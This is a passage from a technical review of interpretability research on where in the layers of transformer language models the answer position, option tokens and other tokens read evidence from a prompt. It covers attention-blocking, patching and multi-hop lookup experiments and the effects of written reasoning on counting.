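Putting the passage after the options did not help FalconMamba or Qwen3-Next. Gemini gained 9 points from it, compared with 21 points when the passage came first. A strong model can therefore do some of the matching between options and passage even when it processes the options first, but much less well.

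The passage still influenced the output when it came last, but that influence rarely led to the right option. Ok and Lee estimated each token's influence by multiplying its input vector by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that vector. In the 21 main models, the passage accounted for 80% of the total influence when it came first and 34% when it came last.

Late reading works much better when the model only has to find an answer and copy it. Ok and Lee gave ten models questions from SQuAD, whose answers appear word for word in the passage, and let them write their answers freely. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The models scored 61.2 with the passage before the question, 49.5 with the question first and 17.3 with no passage. With the question first, they kept almost three-quarters of the benefit of having the passage. This fits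 the finding that the upper layers of Qwen3-8B-Base can copy a name straight from the prompt.

The difference between the two tasks may explain the puzzle. To copy an answer, the answer position has to find and reproduce the right words from the passage. To choose an option, it must also compare what it found with four options, which may word the same fact differently. When the options come last, much of this comparison can happen at their tokens before the answer position reads them.

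Copying also becomes unreliable when there are more passages to copy from. Ok and Lee added four passages that resembled the question but didn't contain the answer. The ten models scored 39.9 with all the passages before the question, but only 24.7 with the question first, which was not far above their score with no passage.

Written reasoning can make up for much of the missing comparison, since each new token can attend to both the options and the passage. When Gemini wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy with the options first rose from 75.5% to 90.9%, and the gap between the two orders fell from 11.8 points to 2.0. The gap roughly halved in the 21 smaller models, but this is weaker evidence because their accuracy with the passage first was 58.1% with written reasoning and 69.3% without it, and Ok and Lee scored the two conditions differently.

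### Changing the reader while keeping the source

Kawada and Kellis tested which positions in Llama-3.1-8B read the reported wrong answer in their arithmetic prompts. They blocked attention to that number from every later token in one condition, and from only the answer position in the other.

Blocking attention to the number from all later tokens had a larger effect in early layers than in layers 20 to 28, but blocking it from only the answer position had a larger effect in layers 20 to 28. Kawada and Kellis found the same reversal on 120 new problems, where blocking only the answer position in early layers had no clear effect (estimate −0.04, interval −0.16 to 0.08).

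Their explanation is that early attention can spread the number to many later positions, while the answer position reads late. For the same model and prompts, a researcher could therefore correctly conclude that early layers matter most after blocking all later tokens from reading the number, or that late layers matter most after blocking only the answer position.

This removes much of the apparent conflict over timing, because the options could gather evidence in the lower and middle layers and the answer position could still read the source in the upper ones. But the comparison doesn't show that both happen when a model answers a multiple-choice question, because these prompts had no options. If the model has already matched the options to the evidence, the answer position may not need to read the passage.

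A direct test would keep the options last and stop only the answer position from attending to the passage in the upper layers. If accuracy fell, the model would need late access to the passage even though the options had already read it. If accuracy stayed the same, METER's broader claim that deep layers do not revisit the evidence would have much better support.

Ok and Lee's results show a limit to what the answer position can do alone. In the Llama and Gemma models, accuracy fell by more than 11 points when the options could not read the passage, even though the answer position could still read it in every layer. Reading from the answer position could still help once the options have been matched to the passage, for example by confirming a detail.

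### How the answer position chooses a letter

Even if the model has identified the right answer at the option tokens, it still has to output that answer's letter. This takes an extra step because the causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones. In "B. attic", the letter comes before the word, so the vector at "B" can't contain information from "attic". Any match with the passage has to be stored at "attic" or a later token.

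Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied this step in Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. They used questions from six topics in MMLU, which come without passages. They describe this sequence at the final token:

1. In layers 19 to 26, "content gatherer" heads attend to the last words of the right option and bring information about it to the final token.
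2. "Correct letter" heads use this information to find the option's letter. The most influential of them is in layer 40. Its query works roughly like "the second item in the list", which matches the key at "B".
3. These heads copy the letter from that position and raise its logit.

The answer position reads the options twice, first for their content and then for the letter. The attention patterns show that the final heads attend to the letters themselves, although the model could have stored each letter at its option's words and read both together.

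Lieberum and colleagues used path patching to connect the steps, taking activations from prompts with a different correct answer. Of the heads they patched, one content gatherer in layer 24 had the most consistent effect on which letter the correct letter heads attended to. In another test, patching 45 components together (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) recovered most of the model's performance.

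The account is less complete for unusual labels. When the researchers replaced A to D with random letters, the simplified version of the correct letter heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. They conclude that the heads rely partly on the order of the items and partly on the specific letters.

They also leave open how the content gatherers pick out the correct option. One idea they mention is that the final token holds a compressed version of the question, each option's words are summarised separately, and the gatherers attend to the option that matches the question. The model would then do the matching at the answer position, although it could have done it at the options, since they come after the question. The circuit therefore shows that the answer position reads the options, but not that the model had already determined the answer at the options.

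Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, tested at which layer smaller models choose the answer letter. In one task, the prompt supplies the fact, as a passage would: "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" They ran each question twice, first with the correct answer as option A and then as option B. They then patched the final token's vector from the second run into the first, one layer at a time.

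In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patches below about layer 22 left the answer at A, while patches from layer 24 up changed it to B. The lower patches failed because later layers restored the original prompt's answer. A single attention head in layer 24 did most of this. Heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 then increased the chosen letter's lead, while the MLPs mainly raised the scores of all four letters together. Layer 24 was also the most important layer on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the best ending for a short text.

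This supports the early-gathering view's claim that the answer position takes the choice from the options in deep layers. Earlier evidence for this claim came mainly from saliency scores. The depth varies between models. The main correct letter head in Chinchilla is at a relative depth of 0.50, while the decisive layer in Olmo is at 0.75.

Unusual labels delayed the process. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the prompt's letters only at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B made a similar switch at layer 23 of 28. Layer 29 was also decisive in Olmo when the right option stayed in the same place but the labels changed from letters to numbers. The researchers suggest that layer 24 may settle the position of the right option and layer 29 its symbol. Llama-3-70B-Instruct followed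 a similar order in the stories about drinks, where the answer position first held a pointer to the right drink and only later its name.

Some models avoid this step because each option produces its own score. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, Akhil P and Shaik, 2026) studies one such model, Laya, a 28-layer encoder in which tokens attend in both directions. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token, and the model reads a score from each marker. When the researchers swapped the names so that they no longer matched the descriptions, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name in 66.9% of 320 questions. Blocking the markers from attending to the names in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at about 90%. The researchers had expected the markers to read the names in the first third of the network. Their result concerns the options' names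 rather than evidence from the text, but it shows that reading by the options need not happen in the lowest layers.

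## Whether other tokens carry the evidence forward

Later layers can use a fact without attending to its source if other tokens already hold a copy. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma et al., 2026) found such copies in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. This vision-language model turns an image into tokens and processes them in the same 36 layers as text.

Each image was a strip of four panels, each containing a letter inside a shape. The prompt showed the image, asked "What is the letter inside the star?" and ended with "Answer:". The image came before the question, as the passage does in METER. At the word "star", the model identifies the matching panel and stores a pointer that encodes the panel's position but not its letter. At the colon, the model needs this pointer to find the letter. Seven tokens lie between "star" and the colon: the question mark, the word "Answer", and formatting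 tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's.

The researchers blocked attention to "star" from the colon, from the seven tokens, and from both:

| Tokens that could not attend to "star" | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| The colon | 99.7% |
| The seven tokens in between | 90.6% |
| The colon and the seven tokens | 25.3% |

The separate blocks lowered the score by 0.3 and 9.4 points, while the joint block lowered it by 74.7. Picking one of the four panels at random would give 25%, so the joint block removed nearly all of the model's information about which panel to read. Blocking the same tokens from the word before "star" preserved 99.9% of answers, so cutting links in general did not cause the loss.

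The pointer only specifies where the model should look. Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing how the model reads evidence, because it blocked attention to the image itself. When the colon could not attend to any of the image, 98.5% of answers survived. When the seven tokens could not attend to it, 96.4% did. Only 2.6% survived when the researchers blocked those tokens together with the 32 attention heads that normally read the letter at the colon. So the letter also reached the colon by two routes, and either was enough.

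The seven tokens come before the colon, so under the causal mask their vectors are the same whether or not the colon can attend to the image. They must therefore hold the letter in an ordinary run too, not just when the colon is blocked.

It is less clear whether the colon normally uses that copy. In one test, the researchers changed the pointer at "star" to a different panel but kept the colon's 32 reading heads directed at the original one. The model gave the original letter in 98.4% of cases, although the tokens in between could have picked up the other letter. This suggests that the colon usually relies on direct reading, with the copy mainly as a backup.

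When Gandikota and colleagues patched the whole vector at each of the seven tokens separately, the answer never changed. The spare copy of the information was spread across several of the tokens, so a study that patched only single positions could have missed it and concluded that they held nothing.

If a study blocks one route and the answer doesn't change, this shows only that the model can do without that route while the others stay open. The model may still use it in every normal run. Researchers also can't estimate a source's total importance by adding up the effects of separate blocks. Here, that would have given 9.7 points instead of 74.7.

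### Tokens that guide attention without holding the evidence

Conversely, even if blocking some tokens from the evidence harms the answer, those tokens may not have carried the evidence. For example, *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* found that upper layers can copy a name directly from the prompt.

The researchers stopped all the tokens around the name from attending to it, but still let the answer position attend to both the name and those tokens. Qwen3-8B-Base then often failed to copy the exact name. Almost half the time, it used different words for the right person, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien".

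The model did worse on two of the five prompt templates, where many of its answers named someone else or nobody. One of these templates lists four items, such as apple, mouse, Nobel and flute, and asks which is a person's name. With the block in place, the model answered "Mouse".

In those two templates, the answer position's attention to the name had dropped sharply in the late layers. When the researchers reset that attention to its normal strength in every head, with the context tokens still blocked, almost all the answers referred to the right person again. The context tokens had therefore mattered mainly because they affected how strongly the answer position attended to the name.

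This guidance doesn't take many layers. On the same two templates, the researchers let the context tokens attend to the name in only two layers, either 5 and 6, 12 and 13, or 19 and 20. Each pair substantially raised the rate of exact copying. Layers 5 and 6 helped most consistently, even though no window of layers that low could extract the name by itself. Early attention to the evidence can therefore matter even when the model retrieves the content much later.

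To test whether the context tokens also stored the name, the researchers blocked the answer position from attending to the name and left the context tokens' attention intact. If those tokens held a usable copy, the model should have found it there. Almost all the answers were wrong names or not names at all.

Short, true descriptions may be an exception. When He, Liu and colleagues added one after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", the model produced the right name more often, though it still failed in most cases. A false description didn't help, and "a human" helped very little. They conclude that a description can store the name if it is true and closely associated with the person.

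They argue that the model couldn't have guessed, since "a physicist" fits Newton as well as Einstein. But Einstein is an obvious guess for a physicist, as Shakespeare is for a writer. Guessing would produce the same pattern, because true descriptions would help, false ones would point to the wrong person, and "a human" would give almost no clue. A better control would keep the description, replace the name with an unrelated word, and measure how often the model still names the person.

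It is unclear why the tokens after the question held a usable copy in the image task but not in this one. The models are related, but one is a base model and the other is instruction-tuned, with extra formatting tokens before its answer. A single capital letter may also be easier to store than a name.

The blocking methods differed too. Gandikota and colleagues blocked attention links before the softmax, while He, Liu and colleagues zeroed the attention weights afterwards. Only the first method increases the weight on the remaining tokens, which makes it easier for the model to use another copy of the evidence held in them.

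### When the prompt contains later copies of a value

Copies may also explain why the effect of blocking a source varies so much between tasks. Kawada and Kellis's knockout test had removed about 60% of a reported number's effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They repeated the test on systems of linear equations, where the model copied a thirteen-token reported answer through a long prepared answer format.

Here the block removed only 2.5% of the reported answer's effect in Llama and 24% in Qwen. Kawada and Kellis attribute the small loss to later copies that made the value available outside its original position, rather than to the model making little use of the reported answer. Late integration still occurred at the answer position, so the model did use the value late, but it didn't need to go back to where the value first appeared.

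If this explanation is right, blocking the later copies along with the original should make the loss much larger, as happened when Gandikota and colleagues blocked both routes. If the loss stays small, the model must be getting the answer some other way, perhaps by solving the equations itself.

The arithmetic and linear-systems results also show why a result about copies on one task may not apply to another. A short number at a single position gives the model few other places to read it from, while a long answer that the model reproduces piece by piece can give it several. Ordinary passages often repeat names and facts, so blocking one mention may do little harm even if the model depends on the fact.

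### Punctuation as a store of context

Tokens can hold information even when they have little meaning of their own. In few-shot prompts, for instance, label words and the colons before them collect information about the examples. Several studies have examined whether punctuation plays a similar role in ordinary text.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text they could reconstruct from a single token. They combined that token's vectors from all layers into one vector, $e_i$, and trained a copy of the model to reproduce the earlier text from it. The score for token $i$ is the reconstruction loss

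$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where $w_1$ to $w_{i-1}$ are the preceding tokens. A low score means that the text is easier to recover. On passages from Wikipedia, determiners such as "the" and punctuation marks had the lowest average scores in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Nouns had some of the highest.

Like a probe, the method can't show whether the model uses this information. It also can't show when the information arrives, because it combines all the layers.

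To see whether these small words matter for performance, Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted them from the prompts of four models with about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used MMLU exam questions and BABILong-4k, which hides the relevant facts among up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. Averaging their results over the four models gives these accuracies:

| Deleted from the prompt | MMLU | BABILong-4k |
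|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| Articles | 39.3% | 37.3% |
| Punctuation | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Common function words | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| Function words and punctuation | 34.1% | 31.6% |
| Only words and marks that GPT-4o judged safe to remove | 38.0% | 34.2% |

Punctuation mattered more on the long prompts, as expected if it helps models keep track of context. But deleting tokens also makes the text harder to understand and less like the models' training data. Removing words such as "in" and "on" can change a sentence's meaning, and even GPT-4o's careful deletions leave unusual prose. The small loss from deleting articles also fits poorly with the storage explanation, because articles are determiners, one of the two kinds of token from which the earlier text was easiest to recover.

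A better test changes the vectors inside the model and leaves the text unchanged. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, ran this test on GPT-2 Small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma-2 2B. Their prompts came from RuleTaker, a set of logic exercises such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Each answer is true, false or unknown.

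One test set the vectors at all periods and question marks to zero after a given layer. If accuracy collapsed, the model needed those vectors. The other test kept only those vectors and set the rest to zero. If accuracy stayed high, the punctuation vectors held enough information to answer the question. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's.

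In GPT-2's last five layers, keeping only the question mark was enough to preserve performance, and removing it seriously hurt performance. But the question mark is the last token in the example prompts, so it may also be the position from which the model predicts its answer. The results could therefore mean only that the answer had already formed there.

The periods are better evidence of storage. GPT-2 needed them in its first five layers. At layer 7 (counting from 0), it still performed well when the periods were the only tokens with any information left, so by then they held enough of the facts and rules for later layers to finish the problem.

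Chauhan and colleagues also swapped single periods between prompts. They took the vector of the period after "Ben is purple", inserted it after "Dave is nice" in another prompt, and asked the model whether Ben was purple. DeepSeek gave the expected answer in about 20% of cases for swaps in most layers, but in about 60% for swaps at layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, while Gemma showed almost no effect. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping the words of the sentence without the period lost much of its effect at the same layer. This fits their hypothesis that information moves from the sentence to its period.

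In another experiment, researchers took rules such as "All blue things are nice" and replaced the vector at "nice" with one from a different rule. At every layer of all three models, at least about 40% of the answers matched that other rule. The researchers took this to mean that the models kept processing the word throughout, but the 40% isn't evidence of re-reading. A swap after the last layer can't affect the answer, because no later layer can read the changed vector, so a 40% match rate there must be the rate at which the answers agree anyway.

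These results make it plausible that some models store summaries in punctuation, but not that most do. The three models were small, and the researchers fine-tuned them because they had answered only 27% to 45% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning may have taught them to rely on the regular sentence breaks in RuleTaker. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with short context windows compress information earlier, but call their interpretations speculative.

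### The routes that METER's test left open

In METER, Li and colleagues blocked only the links from the evidence to the options. The evidence could still have reached the answer directly or through copies at other tokens, and the paper's saliency scores would not clearly show either route.

For all three kinds of question, the flow from the question to the chosen option was stronger than the flow from the evidence. Li and colleagues take the weak flow from the evidence on the harder questions as a sign that the model underuses the passage. But the question comes after the passage, so some of the flow from the question could be evidence that the question's tokens picked up from the passage.

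Li and colleagues did not report the direct flow from the evidence to the answer position separately. They included it in an average over all the remaining pairs of tokens, so their scores would barely show any such flow. A typical discovery prompt has about 336 tokens in its passage, question and options, which makes about 56,000 pairs, and more than 50,000 of them are in this average.

Suppose the evidence is 40 tokens long and each of its links to the answer position is as strong as the average link from the chosen option, which scored about 0.47 on correct discovery questions. Together they would add only 40 × 0.47 / 50,000, or about 0.0004, to the average for the remainder, which was reported as 0.0173. A low score for the remainder is therefore compatible with a strong direct route.

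The masking results are also consistent with these routes. With the options blocked in layers 1 to 24, accuracy on discovery questions was still well above the 0.20 expected from guessing among five options. The model may have ruled out some options without the evidence, or the options may have read it after layer 24. Some of the evidence may also have arrived through other tokens.

The loss of accuracy in that test also has two possible explanations, and both may be partly right. The options may have lost evidence that they normally store, as Li and colleagues assume. Or the options may, through their early attention, help the answer position find the evidence later, as the context tokens did when Qwen3-8B-Base copied names. There is fairly good support for the idea that options store what they read, since Ok and Lee restored most of Qwen3-4B's accuracy by inserting option vectors from a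 prompt in which the passage came first.

The other routes can't fully replace the options, though. The Llama and Gemma models lost accuracy when Ok and Lee blocked only the options from attending to the passage.

METER's block in layers 25 to 36 had no effect, but by then the options could already have held a copy of the information needed. Another result from the vision-language model shows that blocking one band of layers can miss a link the model needs. When the model listed several letters, each comma had to attend to the letter just written so that the model could move on to the next. Blocking this link in all layers made the model repeat the letter in 67.8% of cases. But blocking it only in the first 25 layers left 96.9% of the next answers unchanged, and so did blocking it only in the top 16, because the model could use the link in either range.

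A stronger version of METER's test would stop all later tokens, including those in the question and at the answer position, from attending to the evidence tokens in layers above 24. If accuracy stayed the same, the model wouldn't need to re-read the evidence tokens in those layers, although it could still be reading copies of the evidence stored at other tokens. If accuracy fell, blocking each group of later tokens separately and then in combination would show which groups could still carry the evidence when others were blocked.

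## Tasks that need more than one look at the evidence

Many of the tests so far asked a model to find a single fact. Other questions need at least two lookups, because one fact determines which fact to look for next. For example:

```
The key is in the red box. The red box is in the cellar.
Where is the key? Answer:
```

Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "The key is in the red box" and "The red box is in the cellar," followed by the question "Which room is the key in?" A search for "key" leads to the first sentence but not the second, which doesn't mention the key. Because the question doesn't mention the box, the model has to learn from the first sentence that the key is in the red box before it can look for the red box.

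### When the second lookup has to come later

Suppose both lookups happen at the colon. Lower layers first have to link the words within each sentence, so that the vector at the first "box" also records "key" and the vector at "cellar" also records "red box". At layer 10, say, the colon's query for "key" matches the first "box", and attention copies "red box" into the colon's residual stream. The second query depends on that copy, so the second lookup can't happen before layer 11. Extra heads in layer 10 wouldn't help, because they all work from layer 9's output. The colon therefore attends to the passage again in a later layer, but to a different word.

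The model can also resolve the chain at the passage's own tokens. The second "box" comes after the first sentence, so its representation can include the fact that the key is inside. The representation of "cellar" can then draw that fact from "box". A single lookup for "key" from the colon then finds "cellar". These steps still have to happen in successive layers, but all except the last happen within the passage and could finish early in the model.

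The order of the sentences determines where the model can store the combined fact. If the cellar sentence comes first, the representation at "cellar" can't contain anything about the key, but attention can copy information from "cellar" to "box" in the key sentence.

When the passage comes before the question, a model that resolves chains within the passage would have to work out the location of every object in case the question mentions it. At the colon, the model only has to follow one chain.

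### How many layers a long chain needs

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies how the number of layers a model needs grows with the length of the chain, using strings of letters instead of sentences. The model starts from the last letter, finds the most recent earlier copy of it, and moves to the letter after that copy. This is one hop, and the task is to make $k$ hops. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so the first hop leads to that "b". The nearest earlier "b" is followed by "c", so the second hop leads to that "c".

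A model that makes one hop per layer needs $k+1$ layers, because it first needs a layer to record at each letter which letter came before it. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer can do the task with

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers. The saving comes from letting every position work at once. After two layers, each position can hold the result of one hop from there. In the next layer, each position reads the result stored at the place where its own hop leads, which gives it the result of two hops. The layer after that gives four, and so on.

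| Hops | Layers at one hop per layer | Layers with doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 16 | 17 | 6 |

Sanford and colleagues also trained small models on strings of 100 letters and found that each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could follow. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for up to 8, and six for up to 16, the most they tried. The attention patterns in these models closely matched intermediate steps of the proof.

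They also showed that a model of limited width can't do much better than this, if a standard conjecture about distributed computing is true. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a limit without such an assumption for a different task, the composition of functions. It shows that a model with $L$ layers can't compose $L$ functions in sequence when

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

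where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the length of the vectors, $p$ the numerical precision and $n$ the length of the prompt. This limit has little bearing on real models. For one layer and a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the right-hand side is about 2, while real models have vectors with thousands of numbers.

With doubling, positions within the text combine most of the links, so the answer position doesn't have to re-read the passage for each one, although a longer chain still needs more layers. For two hops, both methods need three layers, and current models have dozens, so depth alone doesn't determine which method a model uses.

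### What trained models do with a chain

Small models have learned both methods. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer on prompts that contained five two-step chains in mixed order. A chain had the form "A leads to B, B leads to C", and the prompt ended with the A of one chain. The trained model did both lookups at the last position:

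1. In the first layer, the second item of each pair copied the first.
2. In the second layer, the last position used A to find B.
3. In the third layer, it used B to find C.

Before the model learned this, it distinguished the five items at the ends of chains from the others but gave all five about the same probability. The correct method then appeared quite suddenly, after about 800 training steps.

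Guo and colleagues found similar guessing in Llama2-7B. They gave it statements about invented names, such as one placing a species in a genus and another placing that genus in a family, and asked for the species' family. Adding one unrelated chain of such statements cut the probability of the right answer by about half. After they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 prompts with one unrelated chain each, it usually answered correctly even with five chains in the prompt. They infer that it had learned to find the genus first and then its family, since that method works with any number of unrelated chains. However, the evidence for this in Llama is mainly its answers, which another method could also produce.

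Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer model on short programs with lines such as "b=8", "q=b" and "z=q". The last line named the variable whose value the model had to give. Chains of assignments had up to four steps, and the programs included unrelated chains as distractions. The model got more than 99.9% of new programs right, and it resolves chains before the answer position reads them.

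Wu and colleagues traced the value through the model by changing the number at the start of the chain and patching vectors from the run on the changed program into the run on the original. In layers 6 to 9, the value moved from line to line along the right-hand sides of the assignments. It reached the variable in the query by layer 10, and heads in layer 11 passed it to the answer position. The tokens in the assignments can't attend to the query, so the model had to work out the variables' values there without information about which one it would need. The trace was weaker for longer chains, and in four-step programs it disappeared after the second step.

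The model also used a shortcut. When the right number was on the first line, the answer position usually copied it in the lowest layers. The model had learned early in training that the first line was a good guess, and it kept using the shortcut but overrode it when the chain led to another line. What the answer position reads early can therefore be a first guess that later layers correct.

The direction of the chains may help explain why the two models learned different methods. In the programs, the value comes first and the model can pick it up at each later line, as when the cellar sentence comes before the key sentence. In Guo and colleagues' prompts, the queried item comes first and the answer last. Both models were small and learned only one task, so neither result shows what a large model does with ordinary prose.

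Some evidence comes from larger models. In the stories about drinks, Llama-3-70B-Instruct made two lookups from the answer position, the first for a pointer to the right drink and the second for its name. Prakash and colleagues found a further lookup when the story also included a statement that one character could see what the other was doing. The model used this statement to retrieve information about the character being watched, and then updated what the observer would believe.

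However, a story with several steps doesn't always need several lookups in sequence. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". The models then had to complete "Box 1 contains the". People might solve this by updating a list of each box's contents after every instruction.

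The researchers used linear probes to look for such a list in the last token's vector in CodeLlama-13B. Probes trained to predict which box held an object mentioned in the prompt were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes trained to predict only whether the object was in the queried box were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The queried box's earlier contents did not appear in lower layers than its final contents, which they would have if successive layers applied the instructions one after another.

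Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel at the last token. For "put" instructions, heads in the later layers attend from that token to the object's name, which is another case of late reading. For "remove" instructions, the model marks the object with a tag that suppresses it for every box, not just the one it left. The researchers used this fragile shortcut to predict new cases in which the models would fail.

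The model might still keep a list in a form that linear probes can't detect. The task also makes parallel reading easy, because every instruction names both the object and the box. Tang and colleagues suspect this is why the model doesn't track changes step by step. An instruction such as "Move everything in Box 0 to Box 1" would be harder to read in parallel, because the model would first have to determine what was in Box 0.

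A model's layers may not follow the logical order of the steps in a question. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tested chains of facts that models had learned in training. When Llama 3 processed four-step questions, the final answer appeared at the last token in an earlier layer than the first intermediate fact did at the subject. The model may sometimes reach the answer through a direct association. The result fits the earlier finding that computation doesn't consistently move into higher layers when questions have more steps.

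### Layers for retrieval and layers for reasoning

If reasoning requires more successive steps than retrieval, it may depend on more of the model's layers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing layers and measuring the loss of accuracy. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B had to retrieve the value for a given key. Removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, but removing a later layer made almost no difference. On the maths problems in GSM8K, however, removing middle or deep layers caused large losses. In Qwen3-8B, layers 6, 23 and 35 were among the most important, and accuracy fell by more than 50 points in the worst cases.

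Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval relies on shallow layers and reasoning on middle and deep ones, but they scored the two tasks differently. For retrieval, they compared the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, while for reasoning on GSM8K, the model had to write out its solution. The scoring method affected their results on MMLU. When they compared answer probabilities, only the earliest layers seemed important, but when the model had to generate its answers to the same questions, middle and deep layers became important.

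A fairer comparison uses tasks with the same type of scoring. On HellaSwag's text endings, removing early layers from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by up to 30 points, while removing later ones hardly mattered. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, the losses extended into the middle layers, but the largest was only about 6 points. This is evidence that the tasks differ, though much less than the comparison with GSM8K suggests. The layers that mattered most also varied within GSM8K. They were the shallow and middle layers when Llama-3.1-8B solved the problems with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks it to write out its reasoning.

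Removing a layer also can't show where a model reads the evidence. If several layers can copy the same fact, as in the upper half of Qwen3-8B-Base, removing one of them may have little effect. Removing an early layer can damage everything above it, even if that layer retrieves nothing. When a model writes a long solution, it uses the damaged layers for every token, so small errors can build up.

### Reading again while writing

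When a model writes out its reasoning, it doesn't have to fit all its lookups into one pass through the layers. Suppose it starts its answer to the question about the key by writing "The key is in the red box." For the next token, it runs through all its layers again, and "red box" is now part of the text, so a low layer can look up where the red box is. Without the written sentence, that lookup would have to happen in a higher layer than the one that found which box holds the key.

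A model that writes out its reasoning can therefore look up evidence again as it processes the new tokens, so further lookups don't have to happen in later layers. Those tokens can also attend to the whole prompt, which probably helped when the passage came after the options.

Sanford and colleagues show that a transformer can make up for a lack of depth by writing more tokens. A one-layer transformer of limited size needs at least $k$ tokens of reasoning to make $k$ hops, and a number proportional to $k$ is enough. A deeper model can make the same hops without writing anything, in about $\log_2 k$ layers, a number that grows much more slowly than $k$ as chains get longer.

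Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained 12-layer models on single facts about 1,000 entities and on questions that combined those facts. Some models learned to give only the answer, and others learned to write the intermediate steps first. The test questions used entities that had never appeared in a combined question during training. On two-step lookups, the models that wrote the steps got every test question right, while those that answered directly got none right. When models had to find the one entity that met two or three conditions, they almost always failed, with or without written steps. The models learned the facts in training rather than reading them in the prompt, so these results are about combining facts, not about returning to a passage.

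### Counting letters

Counting is a useful test of re-reading because every item matters equally. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard version used 40 letters, for example 22 of one and 18 of the other. After the last letter, the model either answered directly or wrote out its reasoning first.

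To see how much each letter influenced the answer, the researchers fitted the equation

$$y_t = b + \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i x_{ti} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is how strongly the model favours one target letter over the other in trial $t$, $b$ is a constant bias and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. $x_{ti}$ is $+1$ if letter $i$ is one target, $-1$ if it is the other and 0 if it is neither. A model that counts properly gives all positions the same weight $w_i$.

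The direct answers were often no better than a guess between the two letters. The last few letters had much more weight than the rest, the first had slightly more than its neighbours, and those in the middle had little. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the weights were nearly equal and the answers were better. The models had seen the same conversation in both cases, so the improvement came from what happened between the last letter and the answer. For the Qwen models, though, the sampling settings also differed.

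Xue and colleagues could measure attention in four of the models. In these models, the attention at the final answer was mostly on the first and last letters with or without reasoning, even though reasoning improved the answer.

The other letters seem to have influenced the answer through the written reasoning. In a selected trial with 20 letters, Gemma-4-E2B-it attended to each letter in turn as it counted, then went through them again to check. At the final answer, it attended partly to the counts it had written. Qwen3.5-4B did the same in another trial, but without checking. Both models returned to the evidence while writing, so the answer position could use the written counts without reading every letter again.

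The researchers inspected only some of these traces and did not block attention to the letters, so the traces are weaker evidence than the change in the weights. The length of the reasoning also fits this explanation. It grew markedly as the number of letters increased but much less as the two counts got closer, as expected if the models went through the sequence item by item.

The models' direct answers became worse and more confident when the models played ten games in one conversation, even though they were told after each one whether their answer was right.

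### Counting facts in a long passage

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, studied a similar problem in longer texts. They scattered up to 20 short records through a passage and asked models how many there were. Across 12 comparisons of direct answers with written reasoning, the direct answers became less accurate as the number of records grew. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, their median accuracy was 100% with 3 records, 30% with 10 and 0% with 20. Written reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

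They examined the internal process in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using passages of about 10,000 tokens. For direct answers, they replaced the records with ordinary text of the same length. They then restored the original vectors at those positions, one layer at a time, and measured how much closer this brought the model's count to the true number. They also did the reverse, inserting vectors from ordinary text into the original prompt.

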